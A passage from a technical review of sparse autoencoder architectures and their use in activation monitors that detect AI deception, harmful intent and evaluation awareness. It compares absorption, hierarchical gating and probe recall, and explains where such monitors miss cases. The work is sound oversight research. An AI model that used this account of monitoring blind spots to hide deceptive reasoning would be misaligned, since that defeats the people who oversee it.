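To measure what each method loses, Jin and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compared the model's predictions before and after. The score is 1 if the predictions don't change and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than setting the activations to zero. On Gemma, C²R scored 0.963, ordinary batch top-k 0.962 and Matryoshka 0.960. On Qwen, C²R and Matryoshka both scored 0.987, slightly below batch top-k at 0.989. By this measure, none of the methods loses much, and the paper's claim that C²R preserves reconstruction while Matryoshka doesn't looks overstated.

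Both penalties treat overlap between latents as a fault, but a model may represent two distinct concepts with similar directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R could suppress latents for such concepts. Different kinds of deception might well have similar directions.

### A core that does not count towards the limit

A general latent stops firing because firing uses up part of a limited budget, so another remedy is to exempt some latents from that budget. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) exempt a small core of latents, which they select over repeated training runs.

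Each run trains a Matryoshka SAE in which the core, a set of latents kept from the previous run, takes part in every reconstruction. The researchers then score the latents in the core and the smallest level. A latent's score on a token is its activation multiplied by how sensitive the model's next-token loss is to a change along the latent's direction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, copy only those latents' encoder directions into the next run, and start everything else from scratch. After seven runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents had been selected for the core in both of the last two. New SAEs trained with these 197 latents as the core had lower absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but at the lowest L0 their latents became much harder to interpret automatically.

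Because the limit on active latents doesn't apply to the core, these SAEs have more active latents than the comparison SAEs. The researchers therefore also trained versions with the usual limit on all latents and saw similar trends. When they used 197 random directions as the core instead, training drove the use of those latents towards zero. The selected directions are therefore useful for reconstruction, but this doesn't show that they detect every instance of a concept. Training also resets each core latent's threshold, so its recall can change from one SAE to the next even though its encoder direction stays fixed.

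The selection rule makes this method a poor fit for rare concepts. The rule combines a latent's scores over tokens by taking a high percentile, such as the 99th. A latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens, as one for deception probably would, has a 99th-percentile score of zero and could never enter the core.

### How many latents should fire?

All these methods leave the choice of L0 to the researcher. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, roughly the number of features present on an average input, and that most SAEs have an L0 below it. Researchers often treat L0 instead as a matter of preference, with a lower value giving a sparser code and a higher one giving better reconstruction.

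In their simplest experiment, five features were each present 40% of the time, so an input had two on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five. The researchers then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, that component was negative too. This resembles hedging, except that the SAE has too few active latents rather than too few latents in its dictionary.

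The cause is the reconstruction error, which can be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the true one. In a larger toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary limited to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. A correct SAE would therefore look worse than a wrong one on the usual plots of sparsity against reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs explain two to five points less variance, which may not mean that their dictionaries are worse, but worse reconstruction is not evidence of a better dictionary either.

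Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model, so the researchers suggest judging L0 by the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix in the same correlated features have more similar decoder directions. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and performance on more than 100 probing tasks peaked near the same point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The researchers caution that this measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one, because the average can be nearly flat over a wide range.

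Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but in the toy model it left many latents correct, whereas too low an L0 damaged all of them. Training recovered the features when L0 started high and was lowered to the correct value, but not when it started too low. Gemma may have no single correct L0, since at 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

The comparisons of absorption above used an L0 of 40, 70 or 100. If the right L0 for Gemma-2-2B is about 200, the latents in those comparisons probably mix correlated features whatever the method. But raising L0 to 200 wouldn't necessarily give a better monitor. Some of the probing tests used 16 latents at once, while a monitor that reads a single latent depends on that latent's precision. In the spelling experiments of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, precision fell sharply as L0 rose.

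### Does a low absorption score mean that the latents are sound?

A low absorption score means that other latents seldom carry the direction that a general latent should have supplied. The general latent may still be wrong in other ways, and experiments that deliberately break an SAE show how wrong the latent can be even when the score is low.

Jin and colleagues removed parts of their penalty to see what each contributed. Applying it to all pairs of latents, instead of to nearest neighbours, cut absorption from 5.9% to 2.6%. But the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.10 to 0.57, so many latents overlapped. Removing the factor $\rho^2$ gave 5.2% absorption and lowered the prediction score from 0.963 to 0.844. Despite this large drop, that SAE had the highest score for automated interpretability, 0.987. Anyone who chose an SAE by absorption and interpretability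 alone could have preferred it to the one trained with the full penalty.

Smaller changes involve the same trade-off. Bussmann and colleagues tried ten nested levels instead of five, which reduced absorption slightly but made predictions and interpretability significantly worse. When they stopped the larger levels from influencing how the smaller ones learn, absorption at a low L0 also fell, but probing and the separation of profession from gender got worse.

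Decoder similarity is also not an independent check on OrtSAE and C²R, because both penalize it during training. A low value shows that the penalty worked but is weak evidence that the latents match the model's features.

The Matryoshka SAEs that had little absorption were also better at separating concepts and did better when a classifier could use only one latent. These results make it likely that many of their general latents are more complete. Those latents may still respond to the wrong things because of hedging, and none of the studies measured a general latent's recall on each kind of deception. Until someone does, developers have more reason to try a Matryoshka SAE than an ordinary one, but no reason to assume that its "deception" latent catches every kind of deception.

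## Do explicit trees and graphs of latents represent hierarchies better?

Matryoshka SAEs and overlap penalties reduce absorption but still produce a flat list of latents, so someone who wants to know which latents fall under "deception" has to work it out after training. Other designs store parent–child links in the SAE and use them during training. Most of these designs have also reduced absorption on the spelling task. The links are often wrong, though, and several designs stop a child latent from firing unless its parent fires, which could make a monitor miss more cases.

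### Where the rule comes from

The rule is older than SAEs for language models. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, studied how to rebuild a signal from a few dictionary elements that are arranged in a tree. If $\alpha_j$ is the activity of element $j$, the rule is

$$\alpha_j \ne 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha_k \ne 0 \ \text{ for every ancestor } k \text{ of } j$$

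This is the same as saying that if an element is off, everything below it in the tree is off. To encourage this pattern, Jenatton and colleagues use a penalty that they credit to Zhao and colleagues (2009). Each element forms a group $g$ with all its descendants, and the penalty adds up the sizes of the groups:

$$\Omega(\alpha) = \sum_g \omega_g\,\|\alpha_g\|$$

Here $\alpha_g$ is the vector of activities in the group, $\omega_g$ is a weight, and $\|\alpha_g\|$ is either the vector's Euclidean length or its largest absolute entry.

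In the example of animals and dogs, this penalty removes the reward for absorption. Put the "dog" latent below the "animal" latent, so that the groups are {animal, dog} and {dog}, and set both weights to 1. If the size of a group is its largest activity, the penalties on a dog are

$$\text{faithful: } \max(1,1) + 1 = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{absorbing: } \max(0,\sqrt{2}) + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$$

The ordinary sum of activities was 2 for the faithful dictionary and 1.41 for the absorbing one, so the order has reversed. Turning the parent off doesn't reduce the penalty, because its group still contains an active child. If we use length instead, the faithful dictionary still has the lower penalty, 2.41 compared with 2.83. But the penalty is lowest, at about 2.30, when the child's direction includes roughly a third of the parent's, so some soft absorption would remain.

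The protection depends on having the right tree. If the "dog" latent sat in a different branch, the penalty for this pair would be the ordinary sum again, and absorption would reduce it. Jenatton and colleagues assume that the tree is known in advance, but nobody has one for a language model, so SAE designers have to impose a general shape or learn the links during training.

### Is a child concept its parent plus something extra?

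A tree of latents is most useful if the model's own representations have a similar structure. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that they do. On their account, the vector for a specific concept is the vector for the general concept plus a refinement that is perpendicular to it, in a sense they define. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, write this as

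$$\text{corgi} = \text{dog} + (\text{corgi} \mid \text{dog})$$

The last term represents what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. The activation $p + c$ in the worked example has this form. Park and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet.

Any vector can be split into a component along $p$ and a perpendicular remainder, so the claim adds only that the component along $p$ is the same for every kind of animal. This would help a broad monitor, because a probe along $p$ would then give every kind the same score.

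The evidence is disputed. The blog post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and its longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, report that the same perpendicular pattern appears almost everywhere, even where there should be none. If so, finding it between "dog" and "corgi" is weak evidence of a hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that the hierarchical structure is robust, but traces it to how often words appear near each other in text and concludes that the directions need not be exactly perpendicular. Even a small departure would change a monitor's scores. If the dog refinement had a component of −0.3 along $p$, dogs would score 0.7 on the animal probe instead of 1.

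These experiments also don't test the activations that monitors read. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the original method covers only the unembedding layer, which holds the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens, and only concepts that fit in a single token. Activation monitors usually read earlier layers, and a deceptive response is rarely a single token.

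### A small SAE under each general latent

Muchane and colleagues built this geometry into an architecture called H-SAE. Its top level is a top-k SAE that keeps 32 general latents active. Each general latent has a small SAE of its own, with 16 or 64 sublatents, which works in a subspace of only 4 or 8 dimensions. The H-SAE runs this small SAE only if its general latent is active, and then keeps only the strongest sublatent. The reconstruction is

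$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \big(z_j d_j + s_j\big)$$

where $z_j d_j$ is the output of general latent $j$ and $s_j$ is the output of its strongest sublatent. The loss also includes the error of the general latents on their own, with a weight of 0.1. Without this term, a general latent could serve merely as a switch for its sublatents.

The researchers trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary top-k SAEs. They also had less absorption on the spelling task, and their absorption increased more slowly with width. In another test, the researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. On a scale from 0 (the same eight) to 16 (none in common), the average difference between English and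 French was 8.4 for the H-SAE and 9.8 for an ordinary SAE. About half of the H-SAE's eight strongest latents therefore still changed with the language.

The links between latents and sublatents in an H-SAE often express relations other than "is a kind of". One "marriage" latent has sublatents for divorce and engagement, and a "Bay Area" latent has one for Stanford. Similarly, Grandien and colleagues found incoherent sublatents in an H-SAE trained on images.

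Keeping only one sublatent also makes the kinds within a branch mutually exclusive. If a response contained one invented test result and omitted another result, a "deception" latent could activate a sublatent for fabrication or one for omission, but not both. The architecture also restricts only parents and children in the same branch. The general latents form an ordinary top-k SAE, so one of them could still absorb another.

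### Why firing together is not enough

Researchers have mostly found links between latents using activation coverage, the same measure as Grandien and colleagues' activation implication. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that two latents can have almost perfect coverage and nothing else in common.

Some false parents fire very often. One latent fired on about 20% of tokens and had no apparent meaning, yet most of the narrower latents that the researchers could interpret had perfect coverage with it. Other false parents have a clear meaning. Latent 1343 fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", and it has three children by coverage. Two respond to narrower cases, such as "Monday". The third, latent 15275, responds to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". It counts as a child because the time latent also fires weakly on these words, and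 coverage counts any value above zero.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a second test. They train a probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires and take its direction $q$. The score for the pair is

$$S = \min(q \cdot d_c,\ q \cdot d_p)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the directions that the child and the parent write. The score is high only if both latents help to write the child's concept. It was much lower for the political latent than for the other two. This test needs coverage alongside it, because a latent for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the "Monday" probe better than the time latent did.

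The test could also reject a true parent. In the worked example, the direction $c$ alone separates dogs from everything else, so a probe could learn only $c$ and give the "animal" latent a score of $c \cdot p = 0$.

### How a Tree SAE works

A Tree SAE arranges its latents in two or four layers, and each latent has either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent at all. If $f_i$ is the activity that latent $i$ would have by itself and $f_i^*$ is its final activity, then for a latent with a parent

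$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f^*_{\text{parent}}(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this gate, complete absorption by a child leads to a large reconstruction error. In the absorbing dictionary, the "animal" latent doesn't fire on dogs, so the gate would also keep the mixed latent from firing. The SAE would then reconstruct nothing on a dog, for an error of $\|p+c\|^2 = 2$. But the gate opens at any positive parent activation, so a parent could fire at 0.01 and leave nearly all of its direction to the child.

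The loss discourages this kind of soft absorption because, as in a Matryoshka SAE, each layer has to rebuild the activation together with the layers before it. Cao and colleagues say the gate and loss together guarantee that the parent's direction will fit the child's concept. Their proof considers one parent and one child, and it allows another outcome, in which the parent learns the child's concept itself and the child contributes nothing. This outcome has the lowest loss in that setting. A parent with several different children can't match all of them exactly, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

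Because of gating, a child assigned to a parent that seldom fires gets little training. Every few thousand steps, the training procedure moves latents that have not fired for more than 10 million tokens to other parents. It defines each parent's capacity $C$ as the training loss accumulated on inputs where that parent fires, and divides this capacity equally among the parent's children. It then assigns children one at a time to the parent where the next child would get the largest share. With two parents of capacity 12 and 5 and four children to place, the first parent would get three children and the second would get one.

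The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small and SAEs with about 24,600 latents. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and far less than ordinary top-k SAEs. They reconstructed the activations better than both and had substantially more pairs that passed the tests for coverage and direction. Latents with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they were not just copies of each other.

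Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs have many more dead latents than other designs, and they attribute this to the rigid tree. In one run, reallocation cut the share of dead latents in one layer from 8% to almost zero. That run used an auxiliary loss to revive latents in every layer. The main experiments used the loss only in the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Halfway through training, the procedure also removes the parents of any latents that are still dead, so that those latents can fire freely. The researchers suggest that a softer gate might work better, and acknowledge that some links in the finished trees still fail the researchers' own test of direction.

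### A forest without gates

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, don't use gating. Their design, HSAE (without the hyphen), consists of four SAEs with between 2,048 and 16,384 latents, and each SAE has to rebuild the activation by itself. Each latent in a larger SAE gets the most similar latent in the next smaller one as its parent. Training updates these links every 5,000 steps and leaves the 20% of latents with the weakest match without a parent, because some concepts may not belong to any hierarchy.

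An additional loss, with a weight of only 0.01, makes the parent's output resemble the combined output of its children:

$$\Big\| z_p d_p - \sum_{c} z_c d_c \Big\|^2$$

Training also occasionally swaps a parent latent's output for its children's. One resulting tree goes from a latent for science, technology and research to one for scientific disciplines, then to separate latents for words such as "scientists" and names such as "biology".

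In this design, a "dog" latent in a large SAE can represent all of $p+c$ without stopping the "animal" latent in a smaller SAE from firing, because the two belong to separate reconstructions. A monitor could read the smaller SAE. But the extra loss treats the children as an exhaustive list, so it discourages the parent from firing on cases that don't have their own latent. If an animal activates no child, the sum is zero, and the extra loss is lowest when the parent is inactive too. The small weight on this loss limits the effect, but a rare kind of deception could well lack its own latent.

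### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all latents at once. The matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, chooses them one after another:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
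3. Set that latent's activity to the dot product and subtract its output from the residual.
4. Repeat with the new residual, up to a fixed number of steps.

After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen. This seems to suit the geometry that Park and colleagues describe, because once the SAE has subtracted the "dog" component, only the perpendicular refinement for "corgi" remains.

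Costa and colleagues tested the design on artificial data with 11 general concepts, three of which had three children each. Standard and batch top-k SAEs absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka SAE separated the two levels but made sibling directions negatively correlated when they should not have been. The MP-SAE reproduced the relations between levels and among siblings, as long as the siblings were not too similar.

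MP-SAEs did much worse on a language model. In Cao and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction of all the designs but significantly more absorption and splitting than ordinary top-k SAEs.

The worked example suggests why. In the absorbing dictionary, a dog's activation has a dot product of 1 with the parent latent's direction and $\sqrt{2}$ with the mixed latent's. Matching pursuit chooses the mixed latent first, which leaves a residual of zero, so the parent never fires. The same happens with other values, because among directions of length 1, an activation's own direction has the largest dot product with it. If a latent matches a whole activation exactly, matching pursuit therefore always chooses it before any more general latent. Such a latent also saves a step, so limiting the number of steps encourages absorption just as limiting the number of active latents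 does.

This would also explain why Grandien and colleagues found no parent–child links in their MP-SAE. Costa and colleagues used the MP-SAE to look for structure that other SAEs miss, and say they were not trying to propose a superior architecture. They looked mainly in vision models, where the MP-SAE explained more of the variation with the same number of active latents.

### Choosing all the parents together

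A tree gives each latent at most one parent, but a concept such as fabrication falls under both deception and falsehood. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, therefore developed the Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE), in which a latent can have no parents, one or several. Adding links one by one can easily produce spurious parents, so the method judges each possible set of parents as a whole. To be accepted, a set has to meet four conditions:

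- All the parents fire together on a large enough share of the child's inputs.
- The sum of their outputs is close to the child's output.
- The match is better, by a fixed margin, than that of any smaller subset or any other set of the same size.
- Adding the child to its parents improves the reconstruction, so the child is not redundant.

Training then alternates between updating the latents, guided by the current graph, and rebuilding the whole graph from the updated latents, until neither the graph nor the latents change much.

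The method also uses the graph to correct absorption directly. It splits a child's direction into multiples of its parents' directions and a remainder, then transfers the parents' share back to them. In the worked example, the mixed latent has direction $0.71p + 0.71c$ and fires at 1.41 on a dog. The correction transfers $0.71 \times 1.41 = 1$ unit of $p$ to the "animal" latent and leaves 1 unit of $c$ with the "dog" latent, which gives the faithful dictionary.

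But the method has to find the link before it can correct the absorption. In the absorbing dictionary, the two latents never fire together, so the pair fails the first condition and the absorption stays. AG-SAE partly avoids this problem by using dictionaries of four sizes, since a latent in one can have a parent in another where the same absorption hasn't happened. When Shen and colleagues applied the correction once to a finished SAE, full absorption fell only from 38.9% to 27.6%.

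Their first test used artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE recovered the complete set of parents for all 24 and rejected all 32 false links the researchers had prepared. HSAE recovered 10 sets and Tree SAE recovered eight. Neither could have recovered the sets with two parents, but each also found only two of the eight single parents. An ordinary SAE also recovered all 24 feature directions, so this test mainly measures how well a method recovers relations and provides little evidence about resistance to absorption.

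AG-SAE learned 30,720 latents on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. About 65% had neither parents nor children, and about 23% had at least one parent. Of the latents with parents, 23.55% had more than one, so a tree that allows only one parent per latent would leave out some of those links.

Shen and colleagues then tested links from several designs on new data. They checked whether the relation between parent and child still held and whether the child still contributed to the reconstruction. They also had a language model judge from the latents' labels whether each link made sense, without telling it which method had produced the link.

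| SAE | L0 | Absorption | Single-parent links that make sense | Links that pass all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, links added afterwards | 50.0 | 51.39% | 69.1% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka, links added afterwards | 50.0 | 12.71% | 30.4% | 25.4% |
| HSAE | 50.0 | 10.24% | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Tree SAE | 40.8 | 5.11% | 23.3% | 18.8% |
| AG-SAE | 50.1 | 9.16% | 76.9% | 69.6% |

AG-SAE had far less absorption than the standard SAE, but HSAE and the Matryoshka SAE both came within four percentage points of AG-SAE. AG-SAE has a clearer advantage in the links, but the first two tests favour it because they closely resemble the conditions it uses to choose its links. The judgement of meaning is more independent, and on that test AG-SAE leads the standard SAE by only about 8 points.

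Less absorption did not mean better links. Tree SAE had the least absorption and the worst links, while the standard SAE had the most absorption but better links than either Tree SAE or the Matryoshka SAE. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, however, Tree SAE had the best links. The two groups used different models and criteria, and each group's design did best on that group's criteria.

One AG-SAE latent, which responds to mentions of an appellant in a lawsuit, shows what several parents can add. Its three parents respond to appellate language, forms of the word "appeal", and the parties in a lawsuit. When all three parents fired, the child fired 98.7% of the time, compared with at most 38.4% for any one parent. In a concept lattice, "appellant" would be close to the meet of its three parents.

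The general latents may also carry more of their concepts. On the spelling task, ablating a letter's main latent lowered the correct letter's score by an average of 3.91 with AG-SAE latents and 3.23 with standard SAE latents. We would expect a larger drop if fewer other latents held part of the letter's direction, but the drop doesn't measure how many words the main latent misses.

### When the parent wrongly stays off

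A gated SAE lets a child latent fire only when its parent fires, so it misses the child concept whenever the parent wrongly fails to fire. For example, if a "deception" latent fails to fire on a false report, the latent for false reports cannot fire either, however clearly the activation matches it.

The original form of hierarchical sparse coding partly guards against this because it solves for all the activities together. If a child is needed to explain the signal, the solution can switch on its parent as well. In H-SAE and Tree SAE, the encoder determines whether the parent fires without using how well the child matches. H-SAE can also fail because of its limit of 32 general latents, since the parent might respond to a false report but rank 33rd and be left out.

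Suppose a "deception" latent fires on 60% of false reports, and a "false report" latent would fire on 90% of them if nothing stopped it. If their misses are independent, a monitor that raises a flag when either one fires has these recalls:

$$\text{without a gate: } 1 - 0.4 \times 0.1 = 96\% \qquad\qquad \text{with a gate: } 60\%$$

With a gate, every input that activates the child also activates the parent, so adding child latents to the monitor can't raise its recall. The child by itself now catches only $0.6 \times 0.9 = 54\%$ of false reports. In a deeper tree, if a latent has three ancestors and each gate opens on 90% of the cases that reach it, all three gates are open on only 73% of the latent's true instances.

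A gate can also lower the absorption score without improving recall. If the absorbing dictionary had a gate, nothing would fire on a dog. The "animal" latent would still miss every dog, but no other latent would carry the missing direction, so none of these misses would count as absorption. Training discourages this extreme case because the reconstruction error is large, but some of the same effect could remain in a trained SAE and might contribute to Tree SAE's score of 5.11%. Shen and colleagues suggest instead that Tree SAE benefits from its lower L0, which is hard to reconcile with earlier results on Gemma, where sparser SAEs generally had more absorption. Comparing the recall of the parent latents would help settle the question, but neither paper reports it.

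Designs without hard gates avoid this risk. AG-SAE's "appellant" latent fired 484 times in the test data, 42 times while at least one of its three parents was inactive. A gate that required all three parents to be active would have removed these 42 activations, about 9% of the total.

Labels for the most general concepts could make a gated hierarchy safer. In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained image classifiers in which people had labelled the top-level concepts and a gated SAE discovered the finer ones below them. On five datasets, average AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 for the labelled concepts and from 0.79 to 0.94 for the discovered ones. If a person confirms that a finer concept is present, the system can also mark its parent as present, which corrects the error if the parent had been missed.

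## How should a monitor for a broad category be built and tested?

No SAE design described so far guarantees that its general latent fires on every kind of the general concept. But a monitor does not have to depend on one latent. A developer who wants to detect deception has at least four options:

- Read one general latent, such as one labelled "deception".
- Train a small classifier on a group of latents.
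- Train a supervised probe on the model's activations, without an SAE.
- Build a detector for each kind of deception and raise a flag when any of them fires.

### What absorption does to each design

In the absorbing dictionary for animals ($p$) and dogs ($p+c$), the parent latent's activity $z_1$ on a dog is 0 and the mixed latent's activity $z_2$ is $\sqrt{2}$. A monitor that reads only the parent latent misses every dog. Yet the SAE's reconstruction still contains the animal direction at full strength:

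$$p\cdot\hat{x} = z_1\,(p\cdot p) + z_2\,\Big(p\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}}\Big) = 0 + \sqrt{2}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = 1$$

On other animals $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the result is again 1. A classifier that gives the parent latent a weight of 1 and the mixed latent a weight of 0.71 therefore detects every animal. More generally, reading any direction $v$ from the reconstruction gives, apart from a constant, the sum of all the latents' activities, each weighted by $v\cdot d_j$, where $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$.

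The classifier must learn these weights from labelled examples. If the training set contains no dogs, the mixed latent is zero on every example, so the data provide no evidence for giving it any weight, and the classifier will miss every dog. A probe trained on the activations of the same examples only has to separate $p$ from zero. It learns the direction $p$ and still gives a dog a score of $p\cdot(p+c) = 1$.

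| Design | Dogs in the training labels | No dogs in the training labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" latent alone | Misses dogs | Misses dogs |
| Classifier on the latents | Catches dogs | Misses dogs |
| Probe on the activations | Catches dogs | Catches dogs |
| One detector per kind, joined by "or" | Catches dogs | Catches dogs only if another kind's detector responds to them |

The classifier can also miss a kind that is rare in the labeled examples. Developers often give it only the latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples. If dogs make up 20% of the animals in the training set, the mixed latent averages 0.28 on animals and zero elsewhere, so it ranks high. If dogs make up 1%, the average is 0.014, and many unrelated latents could rank above it. In the spelling experiments, dozens of latents sometimes absorbed the same letter, and a classifier limited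 to 16 latents would leave most of them out.

Absorption does less harm when the monitor flags an input if any one of several latents fires, because the absorbing latents can detect specific kinds within the category. But those latents often fire outside the category, as they did in the spelling experiments, so adding them would cause many false alarms. If the detectors are supervised probes, absorption has no effect, but the monitor may miss kinds that nobody listed.

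### What can an SAE add to a plain probe?

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, then

$$v\cdot\hat{x} = v\cdot x - v\cdot e$$

For a concept that lies along one direction, reading the reconstruction instead of the activation adds only error.

The SAE can help when the concept does not lie along one direction. In the earlier example, two kinds of deception have activations $a$ and $-a$, so no single linear probe can separate both from honest responses. An SAE with one latent for each kind could, because a latent's activity is never negative, and the two activities add up to 1 for either kind and 0 for an honest response. Two probes joined by "or" would also work, but only if someone had labelled the two kinds separately.

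There is some evidence that information can be easier to read from latents than from raw activations. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), latents in the early layers of Llama-3.2-1B predicted properties of languages better than the raw activations did. In Gemma-2-2B, the latents did better on phonology, but the raw activations did better on language family and syntax.

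### How do the two compare in practice?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. They first tried five ordinary methods on a model's activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network, and kept whichever did best on validation data. They then added classifiers built on 16 or 128 latents to the options and checked whether the test score improved.

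It did not, even with scarce or imbalanced training data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen a latent-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

An earlier study at Anthropic found a small advantage for latents on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of such advantages to weak baselines. Latent-based classifiers won on 2.2% of the datasets when every method used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they could use each latent's highest value over the whole text. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine information from all the tokens.

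A latent can fail in ways that ordinary test data does not reveal. A single latent for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after they were translated into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The researchers did not test whether another latent had absorbed the concept or whether this one detected only English words.

They also compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Reducing absorption has therefore not yet clearly improved this kind of detection.

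In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to what a safety monitor does. They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The training data used four jailbreaks, and the unfamiliar test data used two others. The harmless prompts also differed, with some in the training data asking how many words a harmful text contained and some in the unfamiliar data asking for synonyms of its key words.

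A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training set. A classifier on about 20 latents fit the training set and did well on familiar test data, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Absorption would produce this pattern, since a classifier on a few latents fails on kinds that its training labels lacked, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which absorption leaves intact. This probe scored 0.0018 lower than a probe on the activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 lower with the SAE trained further on chat. The SAE must therefore have discarded information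 that mattered for the new jailbreaks. The researchers also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it.

Newer comparisons mostly agree. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compares three of the four designs on a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. The best single latent had an F1 score of 0.51 for strands, a common protein structure, while an ordinary supervised probe had 0.82. For helices, another common structure, the scores were 0.73 and 0.85. A probe on all the latents recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's F1 score in the main part of the model, but only about 82% in a later part. So most of the loss in the main part came from using only one latent, as the example of dogs would suggest.

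Tests on artificial data are cleaner because researchers know the true features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes on the activations averaged an F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, while the best SAE design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88.

Some concepts have no good general latent. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether Gemma-3-1B is in a test or in real use. No latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's. For comparison, the main "starts with S" latent in the spelling experiments had a similarity of about 0.6 with its probe.

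One practical advantage of a classifier on latents is that it can be easier to inspect. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a classifier for sycophancy was less accurate on latents than on raw activations, but it put nearly all its weight on a few latents that people could examine. The classifier on raw activations spread its weight over thousands of dimensions.

### Should SAEs search for unknown kinds instead?

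Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong use of SAEs, which is detecting a concept that someone has already named. They argue that SAEs are more promising for listing candidate concepts when nobody can name the concept in advance.

Their main example is a search for what makes people click on headlines. Researchers find latents that predict clicks, have a language model describe each one, and then label each headline by whether it has the described property. This last step doesn't use the latent, so it can catch headlines the latent missed. A monitor has no such step, so it misses everything its latent misses.

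Peng and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the most important problems may involve known concepts. Deception is a known concept, but the kinds of deception that a monitor misses may be unknown, so a developer can use latents to look for those kinds and a probe to detect deception. Suppose a probe has missed 50 deceptive responses, and a latent for financial reports is much more active on them than on the responses that the probe caught. The developer can write new honest and deceptive financial reports and measure the probe's recall on them. If recall is low, the developer can add the reports to the probe's training data, and the finished monitor will not depend on the latent.

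SAEs have already helped with a related task, finding flaws in datasets. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only their harmless prompts included questions. They corrected the data, which presumably improved their linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in another dataset with both an SAE and an ordinary probe. When they ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

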